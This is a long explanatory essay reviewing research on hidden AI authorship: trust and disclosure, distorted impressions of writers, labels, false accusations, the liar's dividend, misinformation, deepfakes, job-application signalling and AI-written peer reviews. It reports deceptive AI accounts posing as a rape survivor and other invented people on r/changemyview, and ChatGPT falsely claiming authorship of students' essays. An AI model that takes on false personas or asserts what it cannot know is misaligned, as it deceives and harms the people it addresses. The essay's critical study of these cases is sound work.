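People might disclose their use of AI because they fear being found out. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when somebody else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure would cut trust in JT to 4.0. If JT had AI help with the social media post, disclosing this would lower trust by 0.79 points (5.59 − 4.80), while being exposed would lower it by 1.59 (5.59 − 4.0). Silence would therefore lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 50%. For the work email,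 disclosure lowers trust by only 0.15 points, so the threshold falls to about 10%. Detectors have made exposure more likely for students and journalists, but hardly anyone uses them to check personal messages, such as a friend's birthday message.

Readers don't intend to penalize writers for disclosing AI use. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study rated the importance of disclosure at 5.4 out of 7 and, on average, expected it to leave their own view of a text about the same. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people viewed open use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. Readers can rarely make that comparison outside an experiment, because they see one writer disclose AI use and many others say nothing, and they assume the others wrote everything themselves.

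The penalty may shrink as AI help becomes normal. Nakano and colleagues found that participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which reports a similar penalty in creative writing, calls it an open question whether the effect will persist, diminish or reverse.

### What AI help does to a writer's image

Readers who take a text for a person's own work also use it to judge what that person is like. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects those judgements. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph for each, working from the writer's own paragraph, bullet points, or just a number showing how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition. The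 writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without being told anything about AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted versions 23 points more informative and 10 points clearer. They also rated their writers 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and thought them more optimistic and less angry. The odds that they put a writer in a higher category of education were about five times as great. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same ways. The changes were roughly half as large when the model only improved or rewrote the writer's own paragraph.

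The models also made people seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. This makes it harder for readers of AI-assisted text to tell unsure writers from confident ones.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against the impression given by each writer's own paragraph, which could also be misleading. Someone with firm views and little practice at writing may seem unsure. When writers preferred the AI version, they said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better. It is harder to defend the changes this way when they make writers seem more extreme, since most writers said they didn't want that. Yet warning them that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

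Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. When the team instead generated several versions and chose the one that software predicted would distort the writer's position least, the added extremity fell by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the change, partly because this method also made them seem less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to like its writing assistant therefore has little reason to use it.

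These impressions affected what readers did. In one experiment, 802 readers each had 20 pence and could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return, so sending more showed more trust. Readers sent an average of 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-written. The difference was 2.5 pence when the AI had changed the writer's image a lot, and 0.6 pence when it had changed it little. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did, and again the advantage came from the paragraphs that changed the writer's image most.

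### Labels and persuasion

An AI label may not make an argument less persuasive, even if readers trust AI users less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved participants' opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the label, but it made no difference whether it attributed the message to AI or to a human expert.

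Readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they have to take most reports on trust. Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true and a person had written them. They assumed that AI had produced the articles without human supervision. A label that says only "AI-generated" can therefore mislead readers about an article that a journalist has researched and checked.

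Sahebi and colleagues' results fit less well. Their participants said they would be less likely to use JT's message in forming an opinion if AI had written all of it, even though the message argued for a view on remote work. But these participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people can do poorly, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, Johnson (2025) describes an experiment in which most participants put as much time and money into a story labelled as AI-written as into one labelled as human-written, despite saying that they preferred human writing.

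A label therefore seems a weak defence against a persuasive but misleading argument. It makes readers think somewhat less of the writer, but they may still be persuaded.

### When readers suspect the wrong person

Suspicion harms honest writers even if nobody accuses them. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, people who heard that the email could be either human or AI thought less of Alex than those who heard that Alex had written it. Merely mentioning AI would cause an honest Alex to suffer about a fifth of the full penalty for being believed to have used it, while a dishonest Alex would still avoid the other four-fifths. If readers believe a false accusation, the honest writer suffers the full penalty and may look like a liar for denying it.

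Such accusations are most common where people already expect cheating. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among university teachers can "slide into full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits by students whose colleges had failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered yes, though it had no way to determine this, and the instructor told the class that their grades were at risk. The university later said that nobody had failed the course because of the accusations. It cleared several students, and one admitted to using ChatGPT.

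Someone who suspects from style alone that a text is AI-written is quite likely to be wrong. The inexperienced readers whom Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI-generated, and participants in Nakano and colleagues' study saw signs of AI in sentences that the researchers had picked at random. A reader who already suspects AI may find signs of it in almost any prose.

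The accused writer then has to prove that something didn't happen, and a student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have no drafts or notes to show. Even good evidence may come too late to undo the damage. By the time the Commonwealth Foundation cleared Jamir Nazir, readers around the world had seen his name next to the word "plagiarism".

### When suspicion helps a liar

Doubt about who wrote a text also helps people who want to disown what they wrote. A politician whose cruel email becomes public can say a model produced it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the **liar's dividend**, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

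In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how politicians' responses to scandals affect their support. Participants learned about real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses created uncertainty by suggesting that people can no longer know what is true. Others rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for the story. Both kinds raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

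The false claims worked when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. People apparently thought video was harder to fake than a written report. That was sensible before today's video generators, but video may not protect the truth as well now. The researchers found no fall in general trust in the media, so a single lie may help a politician without making people more cynical about news. However, this kind of experiment can't show what years of such lies would do.

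A politician's denial alone should barely change a careful reader's mind, because innocent and guilty politicians would both issue one. She should care more about how easily someone could have faked the evidence, and text has become very easy to fake. Suppose a leaked memo would raise her confidence in a scandal from 50% to 90% if she knew it came from a reliable source. If she thinks it just as likely that an enemy had a model write the memo, and would have done so whether or not the scandal was real, her confidence should rise only to 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%. A guilty politician benefits from this reasonable doubt even if he never mentions AI.

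It is harder for him to blame a model if the memo can be traced, for example if three colleagues remember receiving it or the ministry's server holds a copy from the day he sent it.

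## Does hidden authorship spread falsehood or weaken knowledge in general?

Hidden AI authorship could lead readers to believe more falsehoods, and it could also take away their good reasons for believing things that are true. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a nurse posts an accurate account of a night when her ward was dangerously short of staff. One reader ignores it because he suspects a model invented it, and so misses a truth. Another reader believes it, but he would have believed an invented account just as readily, so he is right partly by luck.

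Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, treats knowledge as true belief plus "warrant", his word for whatever separates knowing something from just being right about it. A fake can give people false beliefs or make them reluctant to form true ones. It can also deprive a true belief of its warrant, even if the believer never sees the fake. Research on misinformation mostly concerns false beliefs, while philosophers have argued more about warrant.

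### What makes false news spread

The best-known study of how false news spreads, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), is older than today's language models. It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, each starting with a claim that fact-checking organisations had investigated. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the accounts that posted them, such as number of followers.

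Differences between the accounts didn't explain the gap. People who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news, and Twitter had verified fewer of them. Automated accounts sped up true and false news equally. But the false claims differed more from what users had seen over the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. People seem to have passed on false claims because they found them interesting, whoever had written them.

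The study measured sharing, not belief. The automated accounts of that period were also much less capable than those run by language models today, which can argue with strangers for months.

### Does it help to know the source?

If readers depended heavily on knowing where news comes from, showing them the publisher more clearly should help them tell true stories from false ones. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this by asking 562 Americans to judge 24 headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey text, and others saw both the address and a large logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. In a larger experiment with 1,845 people, the logo again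 made no difference.

The researchers' explanation is that readers could usually learn as much from the headline as from the publisher's name. Headlines from distrusted sites mostly seemed implausible even to people who didn't know where they came from. In a later experiment with 2,007 people, the publisher's name mattered only when the publisher's reputation didn't match how plausible the headline seemed. The name made people doubt plausible headlines from distrusted sites and believe implausible ones from trusted sites.

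Even then, knowing the publisher wouldn't always have helped. The team checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. It couldn't determine whether the other 21 were true. Readers who rejected all 120 because of the publisher would have rejected more true headlines than false ones.

Later tests of stronger cues have had mixed results. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Kevin Aslett and colleagues gave Americans a browser extension that rated the reliability of news sites. On average, it did not measurably change which false claims they believed. But in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (2023), Celadin and colleagues found that people were less willing to share false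 posts when such ratings appeared beside the posts.

These experiments named websites, not individual writers, and Dias and colleagues used headlines from 2017 and 2018, when unreliable sites often sounded unreliable. Such sites can now use a model to write like a careful newspaper, so plausible text from poor sources is probably more common. Naming the source changed people's minds when the text was plausible but the source was poor. Whether it would also make them more accurate depends on how often such text is wrong. In the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked, errors of this kind were much more common in the AI-labelled ones, so readers would have had good reason to be more careful with those.

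### More falsehood than anyone wants to read

Language models have made false text very easy to produce, but it can't mislead people who never read it. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown on all three counts. It argues that false stories were already plentiful and that most people read very few of them, because demand comes mainly from a small group with strong political views. Better fakes would also make little difference, it argues, since crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) similarly argues that whether people believe a fake image or recording doesn't depend mainly on its technical quality.

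The 2024 elections were a good test of this view, because many people had predicted that AI would disrupt them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the predicted effects had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) also found no evidence that deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) had significantly affected an election. Cavedon-Taylor suspects that politics already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can't make it much worse, and that they might do more damage where politics is more honest.

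Many false beliefs would never show up in election results. The argument from demand also works better for political rumours than for ordinary mistakes. Few people look for a false story about a senator unless they already dislike him, but someone searching for the right dose of a kidney drug may accept a wrong answer if it is on the first page she opens.

Some evidence suggests that the supply of AI text has grown faster than its readership. AI text is most common on the web's least-linked sites, which probably have few readers. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment they were about as persuasive as its earlier ones. AI had made the propaganda cheaper to produce, but the experiment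 couldn't measure how many people it persuaded outside the survey.

### Two sets of invented people

Someone who hides their identity can also join an existing conversation as an invented person, without having to find readers who want a false story. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, they posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and neither its users nor its moderators had agreed to take part.

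Forum users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. Comments tailored to a user's likely age, sex and politics did hardly any better than untailored ones, which fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about personalisation. The researchers also report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

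The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025, and many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

The experiment is strong evidence that undisclosed AI accounts can change people's minds in a real forum, but it shows less about whether they spread falsehood. A user who changes his mind about housing policy may have moved towards the truth. The researchers also had no group of users who knew the comments were AI-written, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the deception. In the experiments on labelled political messages, the messages were just as persuasive when people knew AI had written them. But those messages argued for policies rather than describing personal experience. If someone says she changed her view of sexual assault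 laws after being raped, much of her argument's force comes from the fact that it happened to her. Anyone who believed such a claim from one of these accounts believed something false, even if the argument was good.

The other case involved a single freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, who didn't appear to exist. On 21 August 2025, Press Gazette, a British publication about the news industry, reported that at least six outlets had removed articles published under her name. *Wired* had published a story about couples who held their weddings inside the video game *Minecraft*, and *Business Insider* had run two personal essays. Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine *Dispatch*, began to uncover the scheme when she offered him a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado, and he couldn't find any such town.

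*Wired* had become suspicious of her separately, because she couldn't supply the details it needed to pay her in the usual way. An editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. Further checks on the people and facts in the story showed it was fabricated. *Wired* admitted it hadn't fact-checked the piece properly before publication. *Business Insider* later removed dozens of other essays with doubtful bylines.

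Believing in a *Minecraft* wedding probably did few readers much harm. They believed the story because *Wired* published it, and its editors had believed an email. Reading the story more closely would not have helped readers much, since neither the editors nor the detectors had found anything wrong with the prose. A missing bank account and a town that wasn't on the map gave the writer away.

### Why recordings seemed different

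Readers of a real freelancer's story about *Minecraft* weddings would also lose something if they could no longer tell it from an invented story. Philosophers have examined this kind of loss most closely in the case of deepfakes.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support testimony in ways people seldom notice. Sometimes they correct it, as when Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up and then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. More often, Rini thinks, recordings improve testimony without anyone playing them, because people who talk about a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, which gives even a dishonest person a reason to be accurate.

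On Rini's account, a recording can serve as an independent check on testimony because believing it is more like seeing something than being told about it. A painting of a temple is only as accurate as the painter chose to make it, whereas a camera records things the photographer never noticed. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing recordings at all. She fears a series of public disputes in which nobody can settle whether a damaging tape is real. People would then treat recordings as another form of testimony and lose their independent check on what others tell them.

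Fallis, the philosopher who defended Wikipedia, raises a different worry, arguing that even a genuine video carries less information when fakes become easy to make. People trust video partly because it used to be hard to fake, according to the account of his work in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes* says that Fallis borrows his definition of information from another philosopher, Brian Skyrms. A signal carries information that something is true if the signal is more likely when that thing is true than when it is false, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. For example, the stripes of a venomous coral snake warn other animals to stay away. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes move into the area, the coral snake's stripes become a less informative warning, even though the snake is just as venomous.

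This is the same comparison that determined how far a reader should believe the swimming pool report, so we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the loss. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 5% chance that a minister has taken a bribe. If the minister has taken one, there is a 20% chance that somebody will release genuine evidence of it. There is also some chance that an enemy will release a convincing fake, whether or not the minister is guilty.

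| Evidence the voter sees | Chance of a fake | Her belief that he took the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Video, when faking is hard | 0.1% | 91% |
| Video, when faking is easy | 2% | 36% |
| Email, before language models | 2% | 36% |
| Email, after language models | 4% | 23% |

The chances are invented, but they show how a genuine video can go from nearly conclusive evidence to weak evidence even though the video itself hasn't changed. They also show why text loses less value as evidence. A forger could always type an email, so the email in this example was already as weak at the start as the video was at the end.

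### Whether trust ever rested on the technology

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini has misunderstood why people could trust recordings. He builds on Goldberg's account of instruments, in which someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even if she never thinks about them. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph relies on photographers and editors to follow certain rules, and on their profession to punish those who don't. Deepfakes break those rules, but so did many earlier fakes. On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

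Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of faked photographs. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to include ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors and pasted-on heads to fake pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, and sold them with dates and lists of the people shown. Newspapers routinely altered their pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody did it. Press photography became more trustworthy when photographers adopted stricter professional standards, although they could still have faked their pictures.

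Rini anticipated part of this objection. She accepts that people have coped with faked photographs, but suggests they managed because they could ask to see a video. She also points out that machine learning lets people produce fake videos quickly and in large numbers, including in response to demands for more evidence. She adds that even if people were wrong to rely so heavily on recordings, they have done so all their lives and would find it hard to stop.

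Fallis's argument is harder to answer with history, because he claims only that recordings lose some of their value. Habgood-Coote accepts that much. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that deepfakes may produce more false positives but that the resulting threat to knowledge could still be negligible. The size of the threat depends on how many convincing fakes there are, and assessments have become less reassuring. Habgood-Coote described most deepfakes as clumsy in 2023, but two years later Cavedon-Taylor wrote that competent ones were nearly indistinguishable from real recordings.

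### What carries over to text

Rini's main fear is that recordings will sink to the level of testimony. This can't happen to text in the same way, because most writing that reports something has always been testimony. A letter describes an event but doesn't let the reader see it, so letters have always been about as reliable as the people who wrote them.

Some of her argument still applies, because writing can also act as a check on what people say. An old email may prove that a minister knew about a problem he denies knowing about. Language models weaken that check only if the email can't be traced.

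Written reports also become harder to trust, indirectly, when recordings are easy to fake. A reporter who describes a protest knows that other people were filming it, which is one reason to believe her. If anyone can fake a video that contradicts her account, readers have less reason to think that an inaccurate report would be exposed. Readers then have to rely more on her name and her newspaper's reputation, and an unsigned report has neither.

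Fallis's argument carries over best, and Harris extends it to fake news stories and fake people. A single email was always easy to forge, so models reduce its value as evidence only a little. The loss is larger for text that used to take a lot of work to forge. Three hundred internal emails that agree in every detail would once have been strong evidence that a leak was genuine, because a forger would have needed months to write them, but their consistency is now weaker evidence.

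Harris thinks warrant depends on how likely convincing fakes of the relevant kind are to turn up in a given place. The mere possibility of a fake doesn't destroy it, he argues, since people have always been able to lie and can still learn from one another. Many people have a motive to fake a recording of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone has a motive to fake one of her saying something dull, so a voter can usually trust the dull recording. Likewise, most people can trust a message from a friend about dinner.

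The Blanchard case shows that this reasoning is less reliable for text. Editors might have assumed that nobody would bother to invent a *Minecraft* wedding, but when a story takes a minute to generate, an ordinary freelance fee may be enough motive. Models also put false statements into articles when nobody intends to deceive, so a reader can't rule out a mistake by asking who would gain from it.

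Harris also suggests that people can protect themselves by getting information from trusted channels. *Wired* was such a channel, and it failed at first. But it had a reputation to protect, so it investigated, removed the story and explained what had gone wrong. An anonymous website would have had little reason to do so.

Habgood-Coote's reply applies to writing at least as well as to pictures, because reporters went through the same change before press photographers, who later followed their example. In the 1880s, American reporters commonly made up details to add colour to their stories, and "faking" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s they saw themselves as a profession committed to facts, and the word had become an insult. Trust in newspapers therefore didn't depend on lies being hard to write.

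Hidden authorship weakens the social rules that Habgood-Coote relies on, because colleagues and readers can't punish someone they can't identify. An editor could sack a reporter for inventing a quotation, but whoever invented Margaux Blanchard can try again under another name. The rules can still bind a publisher that puts its name to a story, but they have much less force on a forum like r/changemyview, where the moderators learned about the experiment only because the researchers told them.

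### When trust outlasts the reasons for it

A loss of warrant might be hard to see in people's behaviour. The readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiments assumed by default that a person had written an email, and they trusted the sender accordingly. If readers in general do the same, surveys could show steady trust while the reasons for it get weaker. Conversely, people might become suspicious of a newspaper that checks everything it prints, and lose true beliefs they still had good reasons to hold.

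Trust hasn't collapsed, but that is little evidence that readers still know what they think they know. A better test is whether they would still believe a text if it were invented. Users of r/changemyview apparently would, since they answered the false survivor as they would have answered a real one. This is fairly direct evidence that readers have lost warrant for believing personal stories from strangers, including the true ones. The evidence doesn't extend to a mathematical proof, or to a bus timetable that the company would quickly correct.

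The evidence that false belief rises in general is weaker. The election studies found no large effect, and the Zurich team counted how often people changed their minds but did not check whether their new opinions were true. Researchers could test for a rise more directly by asking people factual questions after they read ordinary AI-written pages about medicines or local services, where readers want an answer and have no side to take.

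## What happens to institutions that judge people by their writing?

An employer reads a cover letter mostly to learn about the person who sent it, whereas someone who looks up the dose of a medicine wants to know whether the text is true. Universities read admissions essays for the same reason as employers read cover letters, and journal editors treat a careful review partly as a sign that somebody competent has read the paper. Language models can improve all of these texts without making the people who send them any more able. Economists have now measured the effects on job applications in some detail.

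### Why a good letter used to mean something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about job applicants from something that has little value in itself. A **costly signal** is informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill about his paper of the same name, Benzell and Fradkin give the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe doesn't need dead lions, but only tough people can kill one. If everyone gets a gun, killing a lion no longer shows that a person is tough.

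Suppose a shop owner wants somebody to build her a website. Half the applicants are skilled and would do work worth £300 to her, while the unskilled half would do work worth £100. She can't tell who is skilled, but she can see who has sent a letter that properly addresses her request. Writing one takes a skilled applicant £50 worth of time, because he quickly sees what the job involves, but would take an unskilled one £250 worth. Competition from other employers makes her pay what she expects the work to be worth, so she offers £300 to applicants who send a good letter and £100 to the rest. The extra £200 is worth spending £50 of time on but not £250, so only skilled applicants send good letters, and she is right to pay those applicants more.

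Now suppose a language model cuts the cost of a good letter to £1 for everyone. All the applicants send one, so the chance that the writer of a good letter is skilled falls from 100% to 50%, which is what the employer would have assumed without any letters. She offers everyone the average, £200. After the cost of the letter, a skilled applicant's earnings fall from £250 to £199, and an unskilled applicant's rise from £100 to £199.

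The letter would fail to signal skill even if it remained five times as hard for unskilled applicants to write. If writing it cost them £25 and skilled applicants £5, both groups would still send one to earn an extra £200. The signal works only if the reward is between the two costs.

In this example applicants are better off on average, because nobody spends much time on letters any more. But the example leaves out the possibility that jobs go to the wrong people.

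### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for these effects on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, the researchers had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.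 On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. This was a large effect, given that the average winning bid was about $113 and most applicants spent less than two minutes reading the post and writing their proposal. Employers had good reason to prefer higher-scoring proposals, since each extra point was associated with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of this link seems to have come from effort, because workers who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored proposals and also did better work.

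By the spring of 2024, a year after the website had introduced its own AI writing tool, the advantage of a higher score had fallen to $14.85. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. They weren't all alike, and scores overall varied more than before. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Employers still paid something for a higher score, which may mean they hadn't fully adjusted. The later sample included only 1,659 hired workers, so the analysis could have missed a weak link between scores and good work.

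Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, inferred workers' abilities from their bids and effort, and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, and they lose jobs to cheaper bidders when employers have no evidence that their work is worth the higher price. Average pay would fall by 5%. Employers would lose almost nothing, because lower prices would make up for the worse work.

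The simulation removes the signal entirely, but employers in 2024 still valued it more than half as much as before. The 19% and 14% figures therefore describe what could happen in this market if written applications became useless and nothing else changed.

ChatGPT might also have changed the market in other ways, for instance by changing which jobs people posted. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) isolated the effect of the website's writing tool more directly. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with workers who couldn't, before and after its launch in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped people most if their earlier letters had been generic.

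After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51.8%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so a worker who still tailored every letter by hand got less credit for it. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they knew what letters normally looked like.

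Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This may not contradict the simulated 5% fall in pay, because workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters and the data end five months after its launch. Overall hiring and wages can also stay the same while different people get the jobs. Both studies used the same website, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other employers than it might seem.

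### Letters from graduates

Motivation matters more in applications for a first permanent job than in bids for a coding task. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026), reports an experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. ChatGPT was available for half of the experiment, and the companies' recruiters graded the letters without knowing this.

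ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, but there were so few students that this could be chance. The weakest letters improved most. Students who used ChatGPT were not clearly more likely to get an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT didn't measurably improve either. It corrected spelling but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

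The team then had 401 other recruiters grade some of the letters. One group heard nothing about ChatGPT, a second heard that some students had used it, and a third knew which ones. Recruiters in the second group tried to identify the AI-assisted letters and were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Those in the third group gave the best unaided letters higher grades than the second group did, and were much more willing to interview the students who wrote them. Knowing that a letter was AI-assisted did not lower its grade.

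Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward good writers who don't use AI. But recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT graded the best unaided letters about as highly as recruiters who knew that a person had written them. Recruiters who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted gave those same letters lower grades. Knowing that a person wrote a letter may have protected honest writers from suspicion without earning them much extra credit. The evidence is thin, because the experiment had only four top letters, two unaided and two AI-assisted.

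### When AI makes able people easier to spot

In these studies, AI helped the weaker writers catch up, but that need not always happen. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make an employer's judgements more accurate if it improves experts' applications much more than other people's.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are experts. Without AI, their letters score 70 points on average and the others' score 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An employer who treats everyone above 65 as an expert will be right 69% of the time. The table shows what happens if AI changes the averages and she moves her cut-off to the new midpoint.

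| Effect of AI | Non-experts' average | Experts' average | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 70 | 69% |
| Both groups gain 10 | 70 | 80 | 69% |
| Non-experts gain 15, experts 7 | 75 | 77 | 54% |
| Non-experts gain 5, experts 20 | 65 | 90 | 89% |
| Non-experts gain 30, experts nothing | 90 | 70 | 84% |

In the last row, the employer recognises the experts by their worse letters. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and non-experts would have good reason to stop using the tool.

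The table assumes that AI helps everyone in a group equally. In reality, it helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, which makes scores less informative. If this raised the standard deviation from 10 to 14, experts would need to gain four points more than non-experts to keep the employer at 69%.

Cowgill and colleagues tested their model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience, who knew which texts involved ChatGPT, judged who had real experience. Their errors rose by 4 to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT. But when writers came from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became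 more accurate. This may be because experts know the English terms used in their field and can direct ChatGPT better.

In the podcast interview, Fradkin objected that no real expert in data science would take part for $12 an hour. Cowgill replied that the theory only requires some people to know more than others, but agreed that the experiment was a proof of concept. The experiment is better evidence that AI can have both effects than of how large those effects are for real employers.

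The result may be most useful to people who design tests. Cowgill suggests that AI tends to help weak candidates catch up when strong ones are already close to the maximum score. So an employer could set an open-ended analysis, allow any tool, and see how far each applicant gets. This works only while expertise adds something to what a model can do alone, so a task that distinguished strong applicants from weak ones in 2023 may no longer do so.

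### Peer reviews and paper submissions

A detailed review used to be good evidence that somebody had read a paper closely. In 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of some reviews of his submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. The reviews were unusually wordy and asked for odd statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference's submissions for AI text, and the detection company Pangram responded the next day.

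Pangram labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company has an interest in showing what its software can find, but false alarms probably explain little of the 21%. When Pangram ran the same software on the conference's 2022 reviews, it labelled no human review as fully AI-generated.

Each paper received about four reviews. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about six papers in ten had at least one, and one in five had at least two. Two AI-generated reviews are worth less than two separate opinions, since models tend to make the same mistakes. An AI-generated review may still be right, and a paper's authors can check a claimed gap in a proof without knowing who found it. But organisers also need judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a result is important, and they choose reviewers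 they think can make those judgements.

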